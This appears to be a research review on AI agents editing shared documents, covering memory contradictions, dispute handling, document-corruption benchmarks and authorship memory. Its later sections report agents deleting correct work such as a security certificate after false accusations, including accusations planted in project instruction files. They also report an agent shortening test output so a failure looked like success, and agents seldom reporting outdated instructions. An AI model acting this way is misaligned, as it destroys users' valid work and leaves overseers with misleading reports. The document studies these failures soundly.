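Recording those dependencies is the hard part. *PACMI* takes them from annotations in its benchmark and leaves extracting them from ordinary text to future work. The number of possible assumption sets doubles with each new assumption, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million. Systems save space by storing only the smallest sets that support each conclusion, but a long report would still need far more bookkeeping than one sentence does.

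Agents are also poor at noticing when new information undermines something they have stored. *STALE* (2026) tested models on later observations that invalidate a memory without directly contradicting it. Models had to recognize that the memory was outdated, reject questions that assumed it was still true, and act on the new information. The best model scored 55.2 percent overall. A workspace that relies on agents to find contradictions would probably miss many of them.

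### Wikidata's ranks

Wikidata allows several values for the same property and gives editors ways to mark how they differ. References identify where a value came from, qualifiers add details such as dates, and each value has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* explains when to use them:

- If a value was once correct, such as a school's enrolment in 2012, editors keep it and add the relevant dates.
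- If a value was never correct, editors mark it as deprecated and can give a reason. This warns others not to add it again.
- If somebody disputes a value, editors can add a "statement disputed by" qualifier naming who disputes it.

Ranks express the community's consensus, and editors are supposed to argue about them on a discussion page. Ranks also control what readers see, because an ordinary query returns only the preferred values, or the normal ones if no value is preferred. In the pilot example, both figures could have normal rank and a qualifier stating the period. But if Ben marked the full-year figure as preferred, ordinary queries would return only 11, and few people would see the 18, even though it would still be in the database.

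Wikidata's editors seem to record few disputes. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* found debates about who made a work in only 0.4 percent of entries for visual artworks. In the RKD images collection, a specialist catalogue of Dutch art that deliberately keeps contested and rejected attributions, the figure was 8.5 percent. The study suggests that Wikidata's complicated procedures may explain the difference. But the two collections cover different works, which may also account for some of it.

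The study also found that the normal rank is ambiguous. The painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* has a retracted attribution to Raphael at normal rank beside a preferred attribution to Gianfrancesco Penni. Elsewhere, a normal rank can mean that nobody disputes the value. A "reason for preferred rank" could resolve the ambiguity, but fewer than 1 percent of the preferred values had one. On Phabricator, Wikimedia's issue tracker, a contributor proposed adding an "outdated" rank because "normal" covers both values that were once valid and minority views.

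An editor in another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator reported that most new users don't notice the ranks, and that some delete a wrong value instead of deprecating it or remove values that others have already deprecated. This is one editor's account, but a workspace could easily have the same problem if it showed a claim's status only as a small icon.

### The case for resolving contradictions

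Keeping both sides of a contradiction can cause trouble for agents that have to act. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent contradictions as one of four ways agents' shared memory fails. If two incompatible preferences for the same user stay in the memory, later agents will find both and have no principled way to choose between them. The other failures are leaks to agents without permission, outdated information, and memories that nobody can trace to a source.

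In their architecture, each memory records its writer, its timestamp, its provenance and the agents allowed to read it. It can also have a confidence state, a contradiction marker and a link to an older memory it supersedes. When an agent searches, the software finds memories with similar meaning, removes those the agent is not allowed to read, resolves conflicts over time, adds provenance and ranks the results.

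Margalit and colleagues built this into MemClaw, a memory service that their company runs, and tested the live service:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chains of four memories traced back to the start, with the right writers | 50 of 50 |
| Checks in which an agent found a new fact from its own group | 117 of 120 |
| Checks in which an agent found a new fact from another group | 0 of 80 |
| Searches that returned a memory outside the agent's permissions | 72 of 164 |
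| Contradiction trials in which one memory superseded another | 98 of 200 |
| The same, when the service had accepted both memories | 90 of 90 |

The tests exposed a separate flaw that let an agent fetch another group's memory if it had the memory's identifier. The service fixed it the next day.

The contradiction detector worked whenever it received both memories, but a filter meant to block duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 attempted writes before they reached it. "The pilot cut processing time by 18 percent" and "the pilot cut processing time by 11 percent" differ by one number, so a filter like this could mistake Ben's figure for a copy of Ana's and discard it. Margalit and colleagues recommend checking for contradictions before duplicates. They could not tell how many of the rejected writes were real contradictions and how many were exact duplicates from their test generator. They also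 tested their own product and did not compare it with any other system.

"Superseded" in these tests means that the newer memory replaced the older one. The tests did not measure whether the newer memory was true. If the service treated the cut in processing time as having a single value, it could mark Ana's figure of 18 as outdated, although it is still correct for January to June.

In the preliminary IBM report *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) also argue that software should handle conflicts when agents write to memory. They warn that a memory that only adds entries fills up with duplicates, stale advice and contradictions, and that an agent with contradictory rules may switch back and forth between them. They therefore want the software to decide whether to add, update, merge, supersede, quarantine or reject each new entry.

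The altk-evolve system groups similar lessons from agents' past work and merges them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 73.2 percent of tasks with the resulting memory and 69.6 percent without it. The test only compared using the memory with using none, so it doesn't show whether merging conflicting entries helped.

Jayaram and colleagues want software to leave some conflicts unresolved. In their research agenda, they ask when conflicting memories should coexist, and when a search should show the agent the conflict instead of settling it silently.

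When two facts contradict each other, Wang's TOKI chooses one and moves the other to an audit row, which ordinary searches don't return but an auditor can read. For Alice's medication, it could choose the newest entry, choose the one with the higher confidence score, wait for a clinician to decide, or follow a written policy such as a list of approved drugs. Wang warns that an AI judge may choose differently when it considers the same contradiction again, and requires the system to log each decision for reuse.

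### Superseded, mistaken and contested claims

These papers seem to oppose the idea of keeping disagreement visible, but much of the conflict disappears if a workspace marks different situations differently:

| Status | Example | What an agent receives by default | What the workspace keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scope | 18 percent for January to June, 11 percent for the full year | Both figures, with their periods | Both, as current claims |
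| Superseded | "Six people work on the pilot", true until July | The current number | The old claim, with an end date |
| Mistaken | A figure from the wrong row of the memo | The corrected figure | The error, marked as such, with the reason |
| Contested | Ana blames staff turnover for the fading gain, and Ben blames a rise in applications | Both explanations, marked as disputed | Both, with their sources |

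Margalit and colleagues are right about superseded and mistaken claims. The workspace has a better answer in both cases, so an agent looking for the current staff number shouldn't have to choose between six and four. Their example is a user with two incompatible preferences, and such a user has often just changed their mind.

Choosing one claim over another does more harm when the claims are contested or differ in scope. If software treats Ben's explanation as replacing Ana's because he wrote it later, it hides an open question from whoever decides about the pilot.

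Some agents need a single answer before a disagreement is resolved. An agent preparing next year's budget, for example, can't use two forecasts at once. A person could set a working value, such as "assume a 4 percent cut until the dispute closes", and the budget could include a note that the figure is disputed. The alternative is to make the agent wait, which makes sense for decisions about medication but would be too slow for most edits to a report.

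All this depends on somebody choosing the right status. An agent that marks a contested claim as superseded hides it just as a last-writer-wins register would, and *STALE* suggests that agents will make such mistakes. Kwon's tests suggest that agents may also ignore the label, so the sentence containing the claim should itself mention the dispute. None of these papers tests whether agents make better decisions when they receive labelled disputes instead of a single answer.

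### Opening and closing a dispute

Anyone who can read a claim should be able to dispute it, even without permission to edit the text. An objection should identify the exact statement, give a counter-claim or a specific problem, and cite a source if there is one. An unsupported doubt could appear as a question without changing the claim's status, so that one person can't make a whole report look disputed by objecting to every sentence.

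Agents should be able to open disputes too, since they can compare far more documents than a person can. But the workspace should count objections by principal. If Ben runs ten agents and all of them object to Ana's explanation, that should count as one objection.

Closing a dispute needs stricter rules, and neither side should be able to do it alone. Ana and Ben would have to agree or ask whoever is responsible for the report. An agent could propose a resolution, such as "these figures cover different periods", for a named person to approve. *Human–AI collaboration process* similarly leaves the human author to resolve disagreements between sources. In altk-evolve, Jayaram and colleagues keep the command for consolidating memories out of the tools an agent can call while working, because they want people to see and govern that step.

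After a dispute closes, the workspace should keep both claims, their sources, the decision, the reason, the date and the name of whoever decided. The next agent that finds the rejected claim can then see why it isn't in the report. New evidence should reopen the question, and the workspace could automatically prompt a review when a source behind the decision changes.

Sometimes people have to decide without agreeing. Courts handle this with signed dissents. The majority's ruling takes effect, and judges who disagree publish their reasons with it. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. His argument stayed on record for later readers, and in 1954 the Court ruled against segregation in public schools.

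A workspace can borrow this practice. If the organisation decides to extend the pilot, Ana could attach a short note explaining why she thinks the gain has faded. Other editors could reply to the note but not change it. Her signature should cover the version of the report she objected to, so that if someone later rewrites the claim, she doesn't appear to have objected to the new wording.

### Showing which side has better evidence

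Showing both sides can mislead readers if one side is much stronger, a problem journalists call false balance. The hedged sentence in *Human–AI collaboration process* follows the pattern "X has been argued and disputed", which would read the same whether each side had ten good studies or one side had ten and the other had a single anecdote.

A workspace can reduce the problem by listing each position with a description of its evidence. For example, the entry on why the gain faded might read: "Application records from two sites support Ben's explanation. The only evidence for Ana's is one manager's recollection. Nobody has checked staffing records." A reader learns more from this than from a "disputed" label, and can see which records to check next.

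Counting citations can overstate the evidence for a claim, because several documents may repeat one source. If the 11 percent figure in a slide, a newsletter and a budget came from the memo, those documents add nothing to the memo's evidence. Software can use each claim's lineage to group such copies. Agreement among agents is also weak evidence if they run on the same model or read the same file, since they may share a mistake.

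The stronger position should come first, with the reasons for putting it first. A weak objection can move to a linked note instead of taking up half a paragraph. Somebody has to judge which objections are weak, so the note should stay one click away, in the objector's own words.

### Do AI summaries drop minority views?

Many people will read an AI summary of a long dispute instead of the dispute itself. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing public opinion and found that the summaries represented minority views less well than other views.

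For the main test of minority views, researchers asked 1,000 people in the US about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The models summarized the opinions, and a separate model scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

On tariffs, people who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On AI, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and found average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Splitting the opinions at random produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

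The gaps are consistent but small, and they don't show how often a summary left a view out entirely. The scoring model was trained on people's ratings, but its correlation with them was only about 0.48. The two definitions of a minority also covered mostly different people. Some who felt they were in the minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, and one of the unusual opinions came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A short summary could reasonably leave that opinion out, but losing the only objection from somebody who had worked at the third site would matter much more. An average score can't distinguish between these omissions.

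The evidence is less clear on whether the order of opinions affects AI summaries. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites 2025 research for the claim that it does. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but its analysis found no meaningful effect of order on the summaries.

Unlike a public consultation, a shared workspace can already have a list of open disputes and signed dissents. When an agent summarizes the pilot report, the software can check whether the summary links to every dispute or dissent about the claims it repeats. If the link to Ana's note is missing, the software can add it without the agent having to decide whether her objection was important.

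## Tests of agents that edit shared documents

Software can check whether a summary of the pilot report links to Ana's dissent because the workspace has a list of dissents, but it has no list of the words and numbers that an agent should leave alone. To measure how often agents damage these, researchers set tasks whose correct results they already know and compare the agents' output with those results.

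Such tests measure the failure rate for a particular set of tasks, models and tools. The rate may differ in ordinary work, where requests may be easier and people can stop an agent halfway. The tests also don't show whether a person would catch the errors, because nobody reviews the edits during the test. The tests of MAP-Graph and MemClaw have the same limits. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies Reddit posts in which people describe what went wrong when they delegated tasks to agents. These posts show that failures also happen in ordinary use, but not how often, because people have less reason to post about edits that went well.

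### Making an edit and reversing it

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well 19 language models preserve a document through a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, with documents such as accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and Python code. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document, five to ten editing tasks and some related files that the tasks don't require.

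Checking an edit normally requires somebody to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example:

1. The model receives a non-profit organisation's ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. A perfect model would return the same ledger.
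4. The model starts the next pair of edits from its own latest version, including any errors.

The main test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back after k edits, the reconstruction score is:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

The function "sim" measures similarity from 0 to 1, and each domain has its own version. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and tips count for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not.

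The round-trip test doesn't check whether the intermediate files match what the user asked for, and it misses mistakes that the second edit happens to reverse. A model that changed nothing would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues checked separately that the models were attempting the edits.

### Scores after 20 edits

Every model lost content. These are some of the average scores from April 2026, in percent:

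| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Weighted scores fell by an average of about 25 percent for the three best models and about 50 percent across all 19. Laban and colleagues describe this fall as the share of content corrupted, but a 25 percent fall doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

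An agent's score after a few edits is a poor guide to its score after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 edits. Python was the only one of the 52 domains where most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 domains. Models generally did better on code and highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, so an agent that edits Python reliably may not handle a report as well.

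These scores don't cover models released since, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Those models may well do better, since scores rose from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4, which came out only 16 months later. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives losses of 19 to 34 percent for strong models and under 1 percent for Python. The first range matches the April scores of the five best models, so it probably doesn't come from a new test.

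### What made the losses worse

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for several OpenAI models. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores. The documents in the main test had about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools for reading files, writing files and running code | 89.2 | 68.3 |
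| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Unneeded files made almost no difference at first, but by the end they had lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 6 points. Longer documents also did more harm as the edits accumulated. When Laban and colleagues continued the test to 100 edits, the losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7 percent.

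Surprisingly, tools didn't help. In the main test, models had to output whole files, so they could alter any line. With tools, they could have changed only the relevant lines, but they often rewrote whole files anyway. Each tool call also added to the text they had to process. Laban and colleagues say their tools were basic, so better ones might have given a different result.

They also caution that the absolute scores depend on document size, the unneeded files and the number of edits. Microsoft Research describes the benchmark as a stress test. Few people would ask an agent to restructure a document 20 times without looking at it, and fixing one figure in the pilot report would be much easier than splitting and merging a ledger.

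### Reviewing diffs for rare but serious errors

The average scores fall smoothly, but the scores for individual documents fall unevenly. In some round trips a model returned a nearly perfect copy, and in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for at least 80 percent of the total loss. By the end of 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 percent and GPT-5.4 in 55 percent.

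Spot checks can easily miss damage concentrated in a few edits. If one of ten edits does most of the damage, a reviewer who checks two at random has only a one in five chance of seeing it. After several clean diffs in a row, the reviewer might also read the next one less carefully.

Better models' errors may also be harder to spot. Weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the best models' errors were mostly content that was kept but made wrong. A program can detect a missing ledger entry by counting entries before and after the edit. A wrong amount leaves the count unchanged, and in a diff it looks like any other edit.

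Tasks that restructured the whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, were harder for GPT-5.2 than local changes. They are also the hardest to review, because a line-by-line diff can mark nearly every line as moved and make the one changed amount hard to find. A better check would ignore line order. For a ledger, a program could match entries by date and payee and show only those with different amounts. For the pilot report, it could list every changed number so that Ben could compare the list with his request.

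Asking another AI model whether two versions mean the same thing is a weaker check. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in this role, along with general measures of text similarity, and none of these methods explained more than 25 percent of the variation in the specialised scores.

### Checking that the rest of the file survived

A diff of the visible text can miss some damage. Suppose a spreadsheet cell uses a formula to calculate a value of 18 percent, and an agent replaces the formula with the value itself. The cell looks the same, but it won't update when somebody corrects the data.

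Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, look for such damage by inspecting the structure of the finished file. Their benchmark, from July 2026, has 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, ranging from single edits to work that combines several documents. For each task, a program checks three things:

- whether the required content is there;
- whether formulas, headings and other structures are correct and still work;
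- whether specified parts outside the request, such as other worksheets, survived unchanged.

The preservation check is useful because an agent can do what Ben asked and still break something else. DELEGATE-52 also measures lost content, but only after the agent has tried to reverse its edit. Jiang and colleagues check the file a user would receive. Their program seems fairly reliable. A doctoral candidate who examined 128 of its verdicts agreed with 122, and the program caught 174 of 180 errors the researchers deliberately introduced.

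The best result was 67.1 percent of tasks passed, by GPT-5.5 working in Codex with written guides to each file format. It passed 64.8 percent without the guides and 13.8 percent when it had only a fixed set of document commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 11.9 percent with those commands to 55.2 percent in Claude Code. The large effect of tool choice is another reason to interpret the tool results from DELEGATE-52 cautiously.

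Agents most often failed in three ways. Some completed each edit but lost track of the whole document. Others accepted a file that looked right without checking its formulas. Others turned complex objects into plain text or broke formulas and tables. Long Excel tasks were especially hard, and success on some fell almost to zero.

The researchers built the test files and specified what each edit should leave unchanged. People rarely include this in an ordinary request, so a workspace would have to prompt users for it to run a similar check. For example, Ben could specify "change the summary only", and the software could reject edits to any other section.

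### Damaging correct work after a false accusation

Agents can also damage a document because somebody tells them to fix something that isn't broken. In September 2026, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues) tested this with 365 tasks. In each task, the work is already correct, and the workspace contains records that support it. The agent is then given a message or file containing a claim that the work caused a later problem. The agent can't see the fact that would disprove this claim, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

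In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. The project's history shows that somebody approved the certificate, but only the provider's dashboard could show whether the manager is right. A program then simulates 60 secure connections to the site, which all succeed if the agent kept the certificate and all fail if it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement was available but still deleted the certificate.

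Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7 percent, Grok 4.5 in 27.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2 percent and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1 percent. For some models, the rate depended on the surrounding software. Grok 4.5's rate rose to 43.1 percent in OpenCode, another coding agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 48 and 50 percent in all four agents tested.

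Good records did not always prevent damage. Claude Sonnet 5 cited the supporting evidence before acting in 93 percent of runs, but still damaged the work in 8 percent of those. Claude Opus 5 had also cited the evidence first in more than half of the runs in which it damaged the work. Accusations were particularly effective when they appeared in the project's own files, such as its standing instructions. Agents accepted the blame and made the destructive change in 39.7 percent of those runs.

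The researchers also tried safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without them, the two models damaged the work in 41.9 percent of runs. A written rule that agents must show new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut that rate to 13.2 percent. Software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again cut it to 11.9 percent.

All the accusations were false, however, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly. The test can't show whether these safeguards would also stop agents from fixing real mistakes. If somebody says that Ana's 18 percent in a shared document is wrong, the agent can take the safer option of opening a dispute and leaving the figure in place until a person has checked it.

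### Working around stale instructions

A false statement in the workspace can also survive because agents quietly work around it. Many code repositories include a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files go out of date when somebody moves the code they describe. A survey by Treude and Baltes found possibly outdated references in 23 percent of 356 repositories (cited in Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026, *When Instruction Files Go Stale*).

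An experiment published in November 2026 used three outdated instructions from active projects: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or deleted, for a total of 732 runs.

With the outdated instructions, agents followed the test command in 78 of 80 runs and the procedure in 55 of 80. They never followed the code location, because none of those tasks required it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three conditions, so checking only the final code would not have shown that they had followed outdated instructions.

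The 133 runs that followed an outdated instruction went as follows:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent mentioned the instruction file before following it | 2 |
| The agent later found the right place | 130 |
| The final report mentioned the mismatch | 21 |
| The final report suggested correcting the instruction | 0 |
| The agent corrected the instruction | 0 |

The next agent would therefore meet the same problem. The extra work was small. Sonnet made about two extra tool calls per run when the test command was outdated, and Mehtiyev and colleagues couldn't detect a difference in the other cases. More worryingly, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet had shortened the command's output in a way that made the failure look like a success.

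The agents had good reason not to edit the instruction file, since their task was to fix a bug. DocOps would penalise an agent for changing protected content without being asked. But the agents could have suggested the correction in their final report. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the missing test folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet usually ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

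A workspace could flag any instruction that names a missing file instead of relying on the agent's report. Whoever maintains the instructions should then correct the flagged one rather than delete it. No agent used the old path after a correction, but agents still guessed the old folder from the code's structure in 20 of 80 runs of the procedure tasks after a deletion.

The study covered three instructions, two models from one company and mostly small bugs, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. It measured what agents do by default, not what they would do if asked to report outdated instructions.

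### Revealing what was removed

Agents that do explain their edits can reveal what they were asked to remove. Suppose Ana asks an agent to remove a manager's name from the pilot report before she sends it to a client. If the agent adds "Removed Priya Shah's name as requested", the client learns the name anyway.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such statements revision traces. In three public collections of conversations with AI assistants, they identified 26,753 requests to revise earlier work, and 8.8 percent of the replies contained a trace. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8 percent when the user withdrew something and 5.4 percent when the user replaced something. One developer pasted a whole conversation, including a trace, into a commit message in a public version history.

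They then built 100 tasks, such as writing a message or a research brief for an outside reader, and tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The models worked either in a conversation or as agents that could search files. This is what happened after a user withdrew an item:

| Result | Conversation | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a trace anywhere | 56.9% | 50.3% |
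| Replies with a trace inside the document itself | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| Replies from which an AI reader could recover the item | 13.7% | 13.4% |

Most traces were in the remarks before or after the document, so sending only the document avoids most of the problem. The figures in the second row may also be too high, because people who checked these traces confirmed them in only 3.6 percent of the conversation replies and 7.6 percent of the agent replies. Zhang and colleagues counted the agent's reply as the finished document, but an agent that edits a shared file directly might behave differently.

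When the user asked for an item and then withdrew it, the reader recovered it from 14.7 percent of replies. In matched tasks where the user never asked for the item and only said at the end to leave it out, the figure was 5.9 percent, so the withdrawal itself had an effect.

Telling the model to return only the finished document, without notes, lowered recovery from 15.3 to 4.7 percent. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit lowered recovery from 13.7 to 1.3 percent in conversations and from 13.4 to 3.1 percent for agents. But the filter used the benchmark's list of withdrawn items and required content, and an ordinary workspace would have to compile its own.

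A workspace still needs to record why the name disappeared. It can store the explanation in the change history, where permissions control who sees it, and leave it out of the copy that Ana sends. But the earlier revision will still contain the name, so keeping history conflicts with deleting private information.

### Teams with simulated people

The tests above all study agents working without colleagues. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) put an AI agent in a workspace with up to two simulated people and ran 1,482 sessions. The agent and the simulated people were all the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions. One simulated person specialised in data analysis and the other in interpreting the research question.

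The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data. Another AI model scored their answers from 0 to 1:

| Team | No added structure | With shared memory and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Without added structure, the largest team did worst. In one session, the agent was looking for the first peak in copper. The simulated analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request before it edited the answer. The agent wrote that the peak came in the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th century BCE.

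In the structured version, the team began by recording who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. It then chose which actions needed approval, and from whom. The largest team scored 0.69 with shared memory alone and 0.64 with only approvals from preassigned approvers. It scored higher with both, but sent about three times as many messages as it did without structure.

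Each score has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.06 or slightly more, so only the largest team's improvement is clear. Kotalwar and colleagues acknowledge that simulated collaborators may not behave like real ones. Real people might, for instance, ignore approval requests or approve them without reading them.

The structured teams also didn't justify their answers better than the agent working alone. The lone agent scored 0.28 and the structured teams between 0.18 and 0.23 on a separate measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the evidence gathered in a session supported the final answer.

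## Studies of people writing with AI and reading its traces

If somebody questions the 11 percent figure a week after the edit, it's easiest to ask Ben where it came from. Workspaces could keep far fewer records if people reliably remembered which ideas and sentences were their own and which came from an AI.

### What people remember after a week

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which gave four combinations.

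About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. If they recognized a sentence, they said whether the idea behind it had come from them alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
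|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |

People who had put an AI idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as their own, so they did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

The paper reports these differences as odds. An accuracy of 92.4 percent means about 12 right answers for every wrong one, and 37.7 percent means about 0.6. The odds of being right were therefore 95 percent lower. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds of being right about the idea were 86 percent lower. Either kind of mixing lowered the odds of being right about the source of the sentence by about 64 percent.

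Participants' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes. In the worst condition, their confidence about the idea averaged 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had done everything themselves. More confident answers in the worst condition were slightly less likely to be right. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

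Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. It suggests that people who recognized a sentence remembered who wrote it 62 percent of the time, but where the idea came from only 39 percent. When people didn't remember, they tended to guess that the idea was theirs and that the wording was the AI's.

Some of this may be due to the experiment's design. Participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas, and more than half said that writing style sometimes helped them decide. They also switched between working alone and working with AI dozens of times in one session, which is probably more confusing than most jobs. On the other hand, participants always chose the final text. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when an AI agent makes decisions itself, but they didn't test this.

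Suppose Ben's agent suggests in a chat that the pilot's gain faded because applications rose, and Ben types that explanation into the report in his own words. The version history correctly shows that Ben wrote the sentence. If Ana later asks whose idea it was, Ben may honestly say it was his, and nothing in the history would show otherwise. Ana could find out only if the workspace had saved the agent's suggestion when the agent made it, as well as the report's text.

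The same problem affects formal declarations of AI use. Journals may require them for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and courts may ask lawyers months after a filing which parts AI generated, so an honest author could easily get them wrong. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules can't rely on memory alone and may need software that logs AI use as it happens. They also cite Draxler and colleagues, who found that people avoid publicly naming AI as the author even when they feel little ownership of the text. Some wrong declarations therefore have causes other than forgetting, and a log would help with those too.

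### HaLLMark and writers' sense of ownership

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, an early tool for keeping a log of a writer's use of AI. HaLLMark is a text editor with GPT-4 beside it that stores every prompt and reply, and classifies each prompt as a request for new text or for edits. When a writer pastes in text from the AI, HaLLMark highlights it in orange and links it to the prompt. A timeline shows when the writer was typing and when they were prompting, and a pie chart shows how much of the text came from the AI.

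Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes starting a short story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes starting another in a plain editor that had GPT-4 and a list of past prompts.

Writers felt more ownership of their stories with HaLLMark. On average, they rated how comfortable they would be publishing the story under their own name at 4.92 out of 7 with HaLLMark and 3.39 with the plain editor. The study had only 13 participants, so these estimates are rough, and their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (4.15 to 5.69 and 2.00 to 4.76). The difference was clearer when writers rated how well each tool would help them explain their use of AI to others, with averages of 6.31 for HaLLMark and 3.14 for the plain editor.

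The stories written in HaLLMark contained less AI text (3.5 percent compared with 13.7 percent), although writers sent about as many prompts. This doesn't show that the AI had less influence, because HaLLMark removes the orange highlight from any words the writer changes. One participant said the highlighting encouraged them to modify the AI's text. A writer who rewords an AI sentence ends up with an AI idea in human wording, the combination that people in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment remembered worst.

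HaLLMark partly deals with this by letting writers mark text in green as "AI-influenced", which they did for 3 percent of the text. The software doesn't detect such influence itself because the methods Hoque and colleagues tried were unreliable. The label therefore depends on the writer's judgement, but writers can apply it while they still remember how they wrote the text.

Hoque and colleagues chose to study creative writers partly because an AI system's invented facts do less harm in fiction. A short story has few facts to get wrong, and the study did not measure whether writers caught errors.

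### InkSync and factual errors

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, did test whether people catch errors. Their editor, InkSync, shows each edit the AI suggests inside the document, where the author can accept or dismiss it. It helps people check facts in three ways:

1. It warns the author when a suggestion would add new information.
2. It offers search queries for checking that information.
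3. It has an audit view, which highlights the AI text that remains in the document so that the author or somebody else can check it later.

The warnings depend on the model correctly labeling which of its own suggestions add information. In a check of 200 suggestions, the model's label matched a manual one 97.5 percent of the time. The label doesn't indicate whether the added information is true, so the author still has to check.

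In the main test, 35 people customized emails for a fictional travel agency, recommending things to do in Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. Laban and colleagues had the AI include subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. These are the averages for each session:

| | Without warnings and search queries | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions shown | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
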